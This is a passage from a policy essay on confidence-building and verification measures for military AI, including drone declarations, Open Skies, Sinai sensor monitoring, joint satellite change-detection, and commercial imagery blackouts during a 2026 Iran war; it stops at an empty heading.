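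*Observers* are the most sensitive item. Miotto expects states to find observation of exercises too intrusive and recommends demonstrations of new equipment instead. The Vienna Document already requires such demonstrations for major weapons. The host might show how an armoured vehicle plans its route and corrects it on the way, without sharing the software. States have a real incentive to hold demonstrations because they can show off their equipment. But the host chooses the day, the weather and the route, so visitors see the vehicle at its best and may learn little about how it fails, which is what an anxious neighbour mainly needs to know.

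Miotto partly makes up for this by proposing exchanges about failures. A state whose drone strays would use the Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous incidents, under which each government names a contact point and answers questions from those affected. States would also record each incident's location, equipment and type of error, and share the record over the OSCE's existing communications network. Over several years, these records would show whether a neighbour's drones stray every month or almost never, which a duty officer needs to know when one crosses the border.

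Some evidence suggests that states would accept parts of this list. In May 2024 delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored proposals from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and likely impact. Across the two criteria, talks between armed forces about doctrine scored between 3.3 and 3.5, support for legal reviews between 3.0 and 3.4, and proposals for experts to agree on safety terms and standards between 2.8 and 3.3. Puscas warns that the scores reflect only the states that took part. The delegates also scored each proposal in general, and one who favours doctrine talks may be much less keen to hold them with a particular rival.

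The nearest precedent comes from cyber security. Between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE's members, including Russia and the United States, adopted 16 voluntary measures, among them exchanges of doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities. Miotto regards this as a successful model. Rivals were able to agree on the measures, but Russian cyber operations against other members continued, so the agreement is not evidence that the measures changed anyone's behaviour.

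### A sample declaration

The northern state from the earlier examples might send its southern neighbour the following declaration each December. The right-hand column shows what the southern state could check.

| The north declares | Can the south check it? |
|---|---|
| **Equipment.** We have 240 patrol drones that can navigate without an operator, all based at the two airfields marked on the map. | Largely. Satellites can count drones parked outside, but not identify their software. |
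| **Lost links.** A drone that loses its radio link flies out to sea on the marked route. | Yes, by radar, whenever it happens. |
| **Use of force.** No drone may fire unless an officer has approved that particular target. | No. A breach might become visible, but only after the shot. |
| **Approval chain.** If planning software proposes a target, a brigade commander must approve it after an analyst has checked the original image. | Only in part. Observers can watch the procedure in an exercise, but not in a war. |
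| **Testing.** A unit independent of the developer tests every new image-recognition model in snow, in fog and against decoys. The attached standard sets the highest false-alarm rate we accept. | The standard, yes. Whether the unit follows it, no. |
| **Legal review.** Ministry lawyers review each new weapon, and each update that changes how a weapon selects targets. | The published method, yes. Individual reviews, no. |
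| **Exercise.** From 1 to 14 March, 20,000 troops and up to 200 drones will exercise in the marked area. Software will propose targets but will have no connection to live weapons. | Dates, area and rough numbers, yes. The missing connection, no. |
| **Observers.** We invite two southern officers to the exercise headquarters, where they may watch the planning software work on invented data. | Yes, but they see only what we choose to run. |
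| **Incidents.** Three drones left their planned routes this year. Times and positions are attached. We know of no others. | Often, by comparison with southern radar records. |

The south can check mostly objects and events, and mostly has to take the rules about decisions on trust. The incident list is an exception, and could be the most valuable row. The north does not know which of its stray drones southern radar noticed. If the south has an independent 40% chance of noticing each one, and the north hides five, the chance that the south noticed none of the five is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The north will probably be caught if it leaves out several incidents, although it could easily hide one. The south can compare the lists without revealing what it saw and, if they match, give more weight to the north's other statements.

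Honest reporting also puts a government at a disadvantage, because reporting three incidents looks worse than reporting none, even though a neighbour that reports none may just be keeping poor records. The two governments should therefore agree beforehand that a reported incident will not count as a violation.

### Who has made which promises

No existing international commitment on military AI requires a state to send its rivals a declaration like this one. The main texts set out principles, and the great powers have moved away from some of them.

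| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | More than 50 states | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit, September 2024 | More than 60 states | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 159 votes for, 2 against | Yes | Yes |
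| Declaration of the A Coruña summit, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

The Political Declaration comes closest to the contents of the sample. States that endorse it agree to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life and keep the ability to switch them off. But each government does this domestically and does not have to tell other endorsing states what its tests found or who approved a system. The endorsing states are also mostly friends and partners of the United States, which are not the states most likely to misinterpret the actions of an American drone.

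The three summits on responsible military AI had broader support at first. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the series in 2023, and Romansky counts the Seoul blueprint among the real advances of 2024. The A Coruña text asked states, among other things, to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. Fewer than half of the governments present accepted it, though this was only a small step towards an actual exchange. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off with limits but fears being the only one to observe them. This explains reluctance to limit weapons better than reluctance to describe an oversight office, which would barely reduce a state's fighting power. Some governments may have declined because they expect that describing their oversight now will lead to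 obligations later.

Nearly every state takes part in UN discussions of military AI, but the discussions contain very little detail. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, which asked governments for their views. A second resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. A separate group of experts has discussed autonomous weapons there for years, and its members disagree about what confidence-building measures are for. Puscas reports that several states, including Pakistan and members of the Non-Aligned Movement, insist that such measures must not replace a treaty. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not serve the same purpose as these measures, and that states would need them even if they agreed on one. Both positions are reasonable, but a state that suspects the measures are meant to delay a treaty will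 not put much effort into them.

China's 2021 position paper called on governments, especially the major powers, to use military AI prudently, keep it under human control and refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". Chinese diplomats prefer to pursue these aims through the UN, where every state has a vote, rather than through an American declaration that others are invited to join. The Chinese text is mostly about restraint in aims, while the American one is mostly about good internal procedures, and it is hard for either country to tell whether the other complies. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected from the US-Chinese dialogue would require each government to give the other information, which neither text does.

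Romansky suggests that the talks borrow from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts uses of AI by risk. Negotiators could then discuss specific dangers without first agreeing on a definition of AI, and a standing body could collect information between meetings. Experience with outer space supports starting without a definition, since states agreed on confidence-building measures there without defining a space weapon. The standing body would be harder to copy, because the EU can fine a company that gives its regulators false information, while a body set up by rival states could do little more than make the discrepancy public. The Act also exempts purely military systems, which shows that even close partners are far from regulating them together.

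### Cheap talk and shared tests

Sceptics regard all such declarations as cheap talk, a game theory term for messages that require no sacrifice or commitment from the sender. A promise of human control has the same weakness as the denial in the sample notice, because an aggressive government would make it too. From 1987 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged information about their laboratories every year to build confidence. The Soviet Union took part while it ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Its declarations probably did more harm than silence would have, because they made an illegal programme look legitimate.

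A declaration about software is easier to fake than one about laboratories, because there are no buildings to find. The objection therefore largely holds for promises about the use of force, but it is weaker for claims the other side can sometimes check, such as the list of stray drones.

Shared testing standards avoid the objection in another way, because they can help even if neither side believes the other. Suppose southern engineers show their northern counterparts how to test whether a drone's navigation works despite false satellite signals. If the north adopts the test, fewer northern drones will stray across the border, even if the north reports no results and the south distrusts its declarations. Both states benefit, since neither wants an accident.

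Standards would also make claims about safety more precise. Suppose the north says that its drones stray less than once in 10,000 flights. If each flight carries the same independent risk $p$, the chance of seeing no stray drone in $n$ flights is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the north needs so many faultless flights that this chance falls to 5%, which gives roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

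Claiming a risk of one in 10,000 would therefore require 30,000 flights without a stray drone, which would take the 240 patrol drones about four months at one flight a day each. If the north has made only 2,000 faultless flights, it can claim a risk no lower than about one in 670. A standard that required states to give the number of flights would show that many confident statements are guesses, and the south could check the number against what it had seen on radar.

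Even 30,000 flights support the claim only for the conditions in which they took place. Summer test flights are weak evidence of performance in January, as the fall in Maven's accuracy in snow suggests, and an update to the navigation software may make the old results irrelevant. The standard would have to specify which changes require new tests. If all 30,000 flights had to be repeated after every update, armies would either stop fixing faults or ignore the standard, so a shorter set of tests for minor changes seems unavoidable.

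The more serious objection is military, because a test that makes a drone less likely to stray also makes it a better weapon, and the conditions in which a state tests its systems reveal to an enemy where they may be weak. If the northern standard covers only light fog, southern planners will consider operating in heavy fog. States can reduce this risk by sharing methods rather than results, and by starting with failures that neither side wants to exploit, such as navigation errors near a border or unsafe responses to a lost radio link. A shared test of how well each side's software finds the other's tanks would be much harder to agree on.

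## Monitoring by agreement from the air, from space and on the ground

The southern state could mainly check the parts of its neighbour's declaration that left visible evidence. Rival states have several times agreed to make such checks easier by promising not to hide weapons from each other's satellites, letting each other's camera aircraft fly over their territory, and inviting outsiders to watch a front line for both sides. Most of these arrangements relied on film, paper charts and people with binoculars, but an AI-assisted version would have many of the same problems.

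### Opening the roofs

In two 1972 agreements, on missiles and missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede verification by deliberate concealment. They repeated both promises in the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The promise on concealment did not apply to cover used in normal training, maintenance and operations, so both armies could keep missiles in shelters.

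This exception caused a problem because the Soviet Union could still deploy the SS-25, a road-mobile missile with a longer range, which it kept in garages with sliding roofs. The banned SS-20 was similar enough that one might have been kept in the same kind of garage, and a satellite photograph could not show which missile was under a closed roof.

Under the treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987), the United States could name one Soviet base for long-range mobile missiles and send a request through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Within six hours, Soviet crews had to open the roof of every launcher garage there, drive out the missiles and leave them uncovered. The crews could put the missiles back twelve hours after the request, so American satellites had at least six hours to photograph them. Each side could make six requests a year, for three years at most.

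If one of 20 such bases had hidden a banned missile, 18 requests over three years, each for a different base, would have had a 90% chance of including that base. A commander might still have used the six hours to drive the missile into a forest. Besides satellite monitoring, the treaty initially allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year and let American inspectors keep a permanent watch on the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant.

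The displays allowed the Americans to count the missiles at a base without entering the garages. The north could give the south a similarly reliable count of the patrol drones at one airfield by parking them all outside for six hours whenever the south asked.

The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, ended in 2019, and the last US-Russian promise not to interfere with monitoring of strategic missiles lapsed with New START. A new promise would have to cover methods of interference that barely existed in 1987. For example, a state could paint a launcher with a pattern that a human analyst would merely find odd but that makes an image-recognition model miss the vehicle. The old ban on concealment arguably covers such patterns if their purpose is to defeat verification, but negotiators would do better to mention them explicitly.

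### A satellite agency for everyone else

Promises about satellites mainly helped states that had satellites. In May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed at the United Nations an International Satellite Monitoring Agency that would check arms control agreements and monitor crises on behalf of all members. A UN group of experts concluded in 1981 that the plan was technically feasible and could proceed in three stages. The agency would first interpret images supplied by states, then receive data from their satellites at its own ground stations, and finally operate its own satellites. The experts estimated that even the last stage would cost well under 1% of the world's annual military spending.

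The agency was never created, mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union did not support it. They owned nearly all the suitable satellites, so the plan's first stage would have depended on their pictures. Both already had better information than the agency could offer and could decide how much of it to reveal. The plan also raised the question of who would choose the places to photograph and announce what the pictures showed. A government that disliked a finding could say that its opponents in the UN had voted for it. Moscow proposed a similar agency in 1988, but Washington remained opposed.

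The European Union's satellite centre near Madrid, set up in the early 1990s, now does much of the first-stage work for a group of friendly states. Its work is much easier because its members rarely need it to judge disputes between them.

### Open Skies

In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow observation flights over each other's territory, but the Soviet Union rejected the idea as spying. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, eventually let 34 states from North America to Russia fly unarmed camera aircraft over each other's territory and share the pictures.

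Under the Open Skies Treaty, each state must accept a fixed number of flights a year and may make no more than that number itself. The United States had a quota of 42, according to *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020), and Russia and Belarus shared a quota of the same size. Portugal had a quota of two, according to the Federation of American Scientists. No state may use more than half of another's quota, so no single country can make more than two of the four flights Spain accepts, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

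Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), visitors announce their arrival at least 72 hours ahead but present their route only after they land, usually at least 24 hours before the flight. The host therefore has about four days' notice of the flight but only about one day's notice of its route. The Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that this notice gives the host time to suspend a sensitive exercise, although hiding a whole tank brigade would be much harder. The host may propose another route for flight safety, but cannot put any part of its territory off limits.

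The treaty also limits how much detail the sensors can record. Photographs may have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. The limits are 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Each sensor has a minimum height, because a camera takes sharper pictures from lower down. Other states may help to certify the equipment, and the host provides a ground target for testing it. Host officers fly on the visitors' aircraft, which may not circle over a single point or transmit its pictures before landing.

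After the flight, the two sides jointly seal the film, and each gets the original or a direct copy. Every other party can also request copies, which is especially useful to states without satellites. A state could alter its copy, but it would have to expect its rival to produce the other one, so *The Wilson Quarterly (2021)* is only slightly too strong in calling the pictures tamper-proof.

The main objection to Open Skies flights is that satellites do better. Commercial satellite pictures already had a resolution of 25 centimetres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But governments do not control access to all of those pictures, and the flights also bring officers from rival armies together in one aircraft. The online journal Riddle reports that Georgia and Russia continued to allow the flights after their war in August 2008, each time with Britain as a partner.

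### How the skies closed

Disputes about access later damaged the Open Skies Treaty. Russia limited flights over its exclave of Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres, which Riddle considers slightly too short to observe the whole area. Russia also barred flights within ten kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty requires that distance along borders with states that have not joined it, but Georgia and most other governments regard the two regions as Georgian territory. Riddle notes that at the right altitude the cameras can photograph areas more than ten kilometres away, so the dispute was mostly about the regions' status.

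The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Treaty on Open Skies, citing Russian violations, and was out by 22 November (Davis, 2021, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*). The rule that any party could have copies of the pictures taken on the flights then became a problem for Russia. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but its European neighbours could still photograph Russian bases and might pass the pictures to Washington.

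Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that on 22 December 2020 Moscow demanded that the other parties accept its proposals on data security and access in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states refused but offered to keep talking. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December 2021, about ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. The practical loss was smaller than this timing suggests, because Russian quarantine rules had already made most flights impossible. But any future agreement to share pictures should specify what happens to the data when a member leaves.

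*Making a Better Open Skies Treaty* (2021), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found it difficult to imagine how Open Skies flights could continue without the treaty's two largest members. The flights have continued, but mostly where they matter less. Nearly a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over each other. In 2026 Bosnia's defence ministry announced a German-led flight over the country for May (Avaz, *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*) and a Romanian-led one for September (RTV Slon, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*).

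Proposals to revive Open Skies flights include flying over the Arctic and adding sensors for pollution monitoring or disaster relief. Germany used its Open Skies aircraft outside the treaty to photograph the floods of July 2021. Such work would keep crews in practice, but rivals would still need a separate political decision to allow flights over each other's territory.

### Americans in the Sinai

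Egypt and Israel relied on a third party for monitoring. In September 1975, Israel agreed to leave the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for armoured forces across the Sinai desert, if Americans would monitor the passes. In an interview published by ADST, an oral-history project on US diplomacy, an official named McManaway recalled that both sides wanted the Americans to report any movement towards their lines.

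*Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) describes how the US Sinai Field Mission worked. Crews placed seismic sensors in rows of three running away from the road. A heavy vehicle shook the ground enough to also trigger the farther sensors, so the pattern gave a rough idea of its weight. The signal went by unencrypted radio to a watch station, where two observers read it from a paper chart and looked for the vehicle with binoculars or a telescope. If the vehicle was unauthorized, a US diplomat at the base camp sent a written report to Egypt, Israel and the UN at the same time. The report could arrive within five minutes. A joint commission met monthly to settle complaints.

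American aircraft also photographed the area every seven to ten days, and Egypt and Israel both received the results. The two countries kept their own listening stations near the passes and flew their own reconnaissance up to the middle of the buffer zone, so neither had to rely entirely on the Americans.

The sensors went off about 200 times a day, nearly always for a harmless reason. About 6,000 vehicles a month crossed the sensor fields with permission, and grazing camels and gazelles could resemble people on foot. Rodents gnawed the electrical connections for the salt left by technicians' sweat, until the technicians started wearing gloves. Between February 1976 and January 1980, the mission reported only 90 violations, all minor, or roughly one for every 3,000 activations. The mission could handle so many false alarms because it had people on site to check them.

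The mission also calmed both sides with quick explanations when Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed.

Sixty-seven violations were attributed to Israel and two to Egypt. Vannoni says this was partly because the eastern sensor fields were close to the Israeli lines, while the western ones were well away from the Egyptian lines. A count of alerts can therefore make one side look worse simply because the sensors are closer to it.

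The US Defense Department had advised that far fewer people could run the system by remote control. Washington kept the watch stations because it wanted a visible American presence, and congressional auditors concluded in 1977 that this presence mattered more than the surveillance. Their conclusion is a reason for caution about replacing monitors with software. Vannoni credits the monitoring with a major part in the peace of 1979, though its effect is hard to separate from the two governments' wish for a settlement.

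The monitoring in the passes ended in January 1980. The mission then checked compliance with the peace treaty's limits on forces through weekly photographic flights and ground inspections at least twice a month, according to JTA's *U.S. Sinai Field Mission Moves to New Sinai Location*. The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) says it took over in 1982 and still uses aircraft for verification.

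### The glacier between India and Pakistan

Sandia opened its Cooperative Monitoring Center in 1994 to help officials and scholars from other regions apply such techniques. South Asia was a main focus. Indian and Pakistani soldiers have faced each other on the Siachen Glacier since 1984, and the cold, avalanches and thin air have killed more of them than the fighting. In 2007 two retired brigadiers, Gurmeet Kanwal of India and Asad Hakeem of Pakistan, worked with Vannoni and another Sandia researcher on a plan for both armies to withdraw while ground sensors, aircraft and satellites monitored the empty positions.

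India and Pakistan did not carry it out. India wanted Pakistan to sign a record of the current positions first, and Pakistan feared that signing would legitimise them. India also remembered 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. A sensor could report a patrol on the glacier within minutes, but the warning would be less reassuring because Indian troops would need much longer to climb back.

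### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, an unarmed civilian mission, worked while the war continued. All the OSCE's members, including Russia, approved it in March 2014. The Minsk agreement of February 2015 gave it the task of checking the ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons, using satellites, drones and radar. Its monitors patrolled in vehicles, flew small and long-range drones, watched footage from fixed cameras near the front and studied satellite images, many of them from the EU centre. They published daily reports, so both sides and the public saw the same findings.

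In 2017 the mission's monitors recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations, mostly explosions and bursts of fire. With so many violations, a single report was unlikely to alarm anyone, but the totals showed which sectors were getting worse. The mission normally described what its monitors had seen or heard without saying who had broken the ceasefire. This helped it keep working on both sides of the line, but left readers to argue about who was responsible.

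Drones gathered some of the most useful information. In August 2018, one filmed trucks crossing the Russian border at night on a dirt track with no border post. On 27 October, the mission lost a long-range drone that was following another convoy near the border. The drone had spotted an air-defence system shortly before. France and Germany held Russia and the separatists responsible for the loss.

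Both sides obstructed the mission, but most refusals to let patrols through were in areas outside government control. By the spring of 2021, satellite navigation jamming disrupted the long-range drones so often that some could not take off. The mission recorded each case, but denials were so common that another one gave little indication of whether an attack was coming, much like Russia's refusals to explain its troop movements under the Vienna Document.

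Ukrainian and Russian officers had a joint centre that could follow up incidents on the spot, until Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017. Russia also blocked the renewal of the mandate of the OSCE monitoring mission in Ukraine, which ended on 31 March 2022. The Soviet Union had similarly blocked an extension for the UN force in the Sinai in 1979. Egypt and Israel still wanted monitoring, so they asked the United States to take over the UN's work.

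Plans for a future ceasefire in Ukraine rely even more on technology. According to La Nación's *Ucrania*, the *Financial Times* reported in January 2026 that the United States would lead monitoring with drones, ground sensors and satellites, reducing the need for human observers. The sources hoped that better technology would make it easier to identify who had broken the ceasefire, which would address a weakness of the OSCE mission. But Washington also gives Ukraine satellite information for planning operations, so Russia has much less reason to trust American monitoring data than Egypt had in 1976.

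Monitoring a long front would produce far more images than people could review, so software would presumably sort them first, although the reported plan does not mention AI. If only the United States ran the software, Moscow could dismiss every alert as an American claim, which would be harder to do if both sides ran it.

### One image, two capitals

Suppose the northern and southern states ask a neutral country to photograph their border area once a day. The area covers 625 square kilometres, about the same as the Americans watched in the Sinai, and software divides each picture into 10,000 tiles, each 250 metres square. A daily round could work like this:

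1. The neutral country sends both capitals the same file. They compare hashes, as with the activity logs described earlier, to confirm that their copies match.
2. Each capital runs an agreed change-detection model. The model aligns the new picture with an older one and gives each tile a score for how likely it is to show a military change, such as new vehicles or trenches.
3. Each side lists the tiles above an agreed score. It sends a hash of the list before the list itself, so that neither side can wait and copy the other.
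4. Analysts in each capital examine the listed tiles and mark them as harmless or unexplained.
5. Where they disagree, analysts from both countries look at the tile together. They can ask for another picture or a visit to the site.

On an ordinary day almost nothing changes, but if the model wrongly flags 1% of unchanged tiles, it produces about 100 false alerts. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes one analyst in each capital just over eight hours. If there are also two real changes a day and the model catches 90% of them, fewer than two of roughly 102 alerts are real.

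That workload is manageable, since the observers in the Sinai dealt with twice as many activations. But an area ten times as large would need about ten analysts on each side. The first snow of winter might raise the false-alarm rate to 10% and produce 1,000 alerts in one morning. The agreement should cover this case, for example by having analysts start with the tiles nearest the border and barring either side from treating the backlog as concealment. Vannoni warns that wrong or incomplete information can damage relations more than no information.

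Because both sides run the same model on the same file, their lists should match, apart from a few tiles very close to the threshold. If they don't, one side has probably installed the wrong version or changed its list, and engineers can investigate that before diplomats argue over reported tanks. Matching lists do not make the alerts more reliable, because both copies of the model make the same mistakes.

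### When the lists disagree

The two governments may instead prefer their own models or thresholds. In the next table, each model is assumed to flag 1% of unchanged tiles and 90% of real changes, or 3% and 95% at a lower threshold.

| Arrangement | False alerts on both lists | False alerts on one list only | Real changes on both lists | Real changes on at least one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same threshold | 100 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
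| Same model, lower threshold in the south | 100 | 200 | 90% | 95% |
| Different models with independent mistakes | 1 | 198 | 81% | 99% |
| Different models, each repeating 30% of the other's mistakes | 30 | 140 | 83% | 97% |

When the thresholds differ, the false alerts that appear on only one list are all on the southern list. The north seems to southern officials to ignore 200 tiles a day, and the south seems to northern officials to raise the alarm over nothing, although neither side has cheated. Exchanging the scores as well as the lists would prevent much of this quarrel, because both sides could see that a disputed tile had scored between the two thresholds.

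If the two sides run different models, they have nearly as many disputes, but, as with the two ship detectors, an alert from both models deserves much more attention if their mistakes are independent. In that case, with two real changes a day, about 62% of the tiles that both models flag show real changes, compared with less than 2% when both sides run the same model. If the models share 30% of their mistakes, as models trained on similar pictures might well do, the figure falls to about 5%. Acting only on shared alerts would also miss about a fifth of the real changes.

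A reasonable compromise is to use the agreed model for the common list and let each side also run private models at home, as Egypt and Israel kept their own stations. If the south finds something with its private model, it can ask the joint analysts to examine that tile and need not give a reason. Similarly, under Open Skies the observing state chooses its route without having to explain its choice.

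A shared model gives both armies a copy to practise against. Northern engineers could try different camouflage nets until the model no longer detected the tanks. The Sinai sensors were also unclassified, but they were of several types, and human observers backed them up. The joint analysts should therefore check a random sample of the tiles that the model did not flag, and the two sides should add a different sensor, such as radar, where they can.

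They could also test the model regularly, much as Open Skies crews test their cameras over a target on the ground. Each side would park a few vehicles and tell only the neutral country where they were. If the model found 30 out of 30 test vehicles, both sides could be about 95% confident that it missed no more than 10% of such vehicles in similar conditions. They should report the results separately for each side of the border. A model trained mostly on northern vehicles might miss southern ones, and the north would look like the worse offender, as Israel did in the Sinai for much the same reason.

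Finally, an alert shows a change that may not be a violation, so the analysts need a current list of what the two governments allow. The multinational force in the Sinai ran into this problem after Egypt asked to move tanks and combat aircraft into areas where the peace treaty banned them. Israel agreed, and the two governments ignored the limits instead of changing the treaty, according to the Middle East Institute's *Whither MFO*. If the north and south relax a rule informally without telling the joint analysts, the model will keep flagging tanks that both governments have agreed to allow.

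## Commercial satellite imagery as shared evidence

A neutral country that photographs the border for two rivals needs good satellites. Few neutral countries own any, but they could buy the pictures instead. Private companies sell the same file to many customers, so a third government, a newspaper or the accused state can check a claim without trusting whoever made it. Open Skies members share pictures too, but only from flights the treaty allows. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article on how access to such pictures broke down during the war with Iran.

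### What a picture can settle

Resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, limits what an analyst can recognise. The table shows roughly how many pixels a tank 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide would fill.

| Source | Width of one pixel | Pixels on the tank | What an analyst could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free from the EU | 10 metres | A quarter of one | Burnt ground, large earthworks, big ships |
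| Planet's daily pictures | About 3 metres | 3 | Vehicles have filled a field |
| The sharpest commercial pictures | About 30 centimetres | 280 | Tank or truck, a hole in a roof |

Revisit time, the interval between pictures of the same place, limits what an analyst can detect. If the northern state drives a missile launcher out of its garage for six hours at a random time, a satellite that passes once a day has a 25% chance of seeing it, and half that if clouds cover the site every other day. Most optical satellites also cross a given place at about the same local time, so the north could wait until they have passed before moving the launcher. A brigade that camps near the border for a week is harder to hide. Even if clouds block 60% of passes, the chance of at least one clear picture in seven days is $1 - 0.6^7$, or about 97%.

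Satellite images can't show what is inside an intact building. On 26 February 2019, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot in Pakistan, and Indian officials claimed to have killed a large number of militants. Reuters then published a 4 March image from the satellite company Planet in which at least six buildings at the site were still standing. Defenders of the Indian account replied that the bombs had pierced the roofs and exploded inside. The image gave little support to that explanation, but it couldn't show who had been in the buildings. The remaining doubt may have helped limit the conflict, because both governments could claim success at home and stop there. By disproving such claims, shared evidence can take away a leader's excuse for not striking again.

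Intent is even harder to judge from imagery. Newspapers printed commercial satellite images of Russian camps near Ukraine for months before February 2022, but governments that could all see the camps disagreed about whether Russia would invade.

### How the pictures stopped

In the first days of the Iran war, journalists used commercial satellite images much as a shared record should be used. On 2 March 2026, CNN used them to show the wrecked operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given the full death toll. Images of Minab suggested that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school there while the Pentagon was still disputing this.

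On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. Customers usually get its high-resolution images within a few hours, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Days later the company lengthened the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates the notice of this change to 9 March, while CJR dates it to 11 March.

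According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, Planet consulted experts inside and outside government about the longer delay, but a spokesperson insisted that no government had required it and that it was "Planet's decision". BBC Verify, however, wrote in *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* that the Pentagon had asked for restrictions in March, at least in the copy on an unofficial mirror site. The next restriction applied retroactively to images taken in March, which may explain the difference.

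On 4 April, Planet announced that it would withhold images of the Iran conflict region indefinitely, and it openly attributed the decision to Washington. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do this. Planet withheld all images from 9 March onwards and expected to continue until the war ended, but it would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its email to customers, which CJR obtained, described the request as voluntary.

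Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The company was already limiting who could order new pictures, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces were operating or an adversary was attacking. It called this its own long-standing policy. In March the company promised not to delay pictures of Iran for journalists in its news programme, though it had never given news outlets pictures of allied forces. Its occasional public releases of pictures from the Gulf stopped within days, according to CJR.

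By early July Planet had restored part of the record by releasing about 250,000 high-resolution pictures taken since 9 March, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. The restrictions on images of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza stayed in place, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua's (2026) summary of BBC coverage. The public could now inspect the damage the United States and Israel had done to Iran's bases, but still had far less evidence for most of the places Iran had hit.

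Three news reports in late 2026 covered US pressure to restrict satellite imagery of the Middle East, but none describes a new order. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) appeared on 29 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) on 30 November, and a report by the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il on 2 December. Militarnyi and NEWSru.co.il both relay the *New York Times*, which had published an opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs on 11 November, and Euronews makes the same points. Militarnyi adds that Planet had by then restored some access. The only forward-looking item is a request from the House Intelligence Committee for the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to draft a plan for regulating satellite companies that work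 with the government.

### Aiming missiles and checking claims

An attacker can use a satellite picture to find a target, to confirm that it is still there, and to see afterwards whether the missile hit. After a two-week delay, a picture can't confirm that aircraft or troops are still there, because they may have moved. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that such a delay "solves the targeting problem", and that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. For fixed targets he may be too optimistic. If Iran fired at a radar in the first week of March, a picture released in the third week would show whether the missile had hit. Iran could then correct its aim and fire again, or save the second missile. This is the strongest argument for a long blackout over bases under fire.

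The case is weaker because Iran did not need American companies. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US vendor. Iran had its own imagery, and the *Financial Times* found that it had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. On 8 May, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with imagery. According to Militarnyi, Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, noted that competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped covering. Still, the lack of public evidence proves little, since anyone buying images for Iran would be unlikely to say so. Even a well-supplied enemy is also at some disadvantage when its images arrive later or less often.

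Critics, including Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, argue that the blackout hid more from the public than from Iran (Gohd, 2026, *It probably will start a precedent*). Samson added that aid workers also use the images to track refugees and find damage. Investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still argue about what happened. Without independent imagery, a government deciding within those hours whether to back an ally's retaliation would rely on the ally's account.

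Both sides are right about different places. A delay of some weeks seems reasonable around an American base in Bahrain. But Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that the restrictions also cover parts of Gaza and Lebanon, where American forces are not officially stationed. Protecting American troops is a poor explanation for the restrictions there.

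### A request from the largest customer

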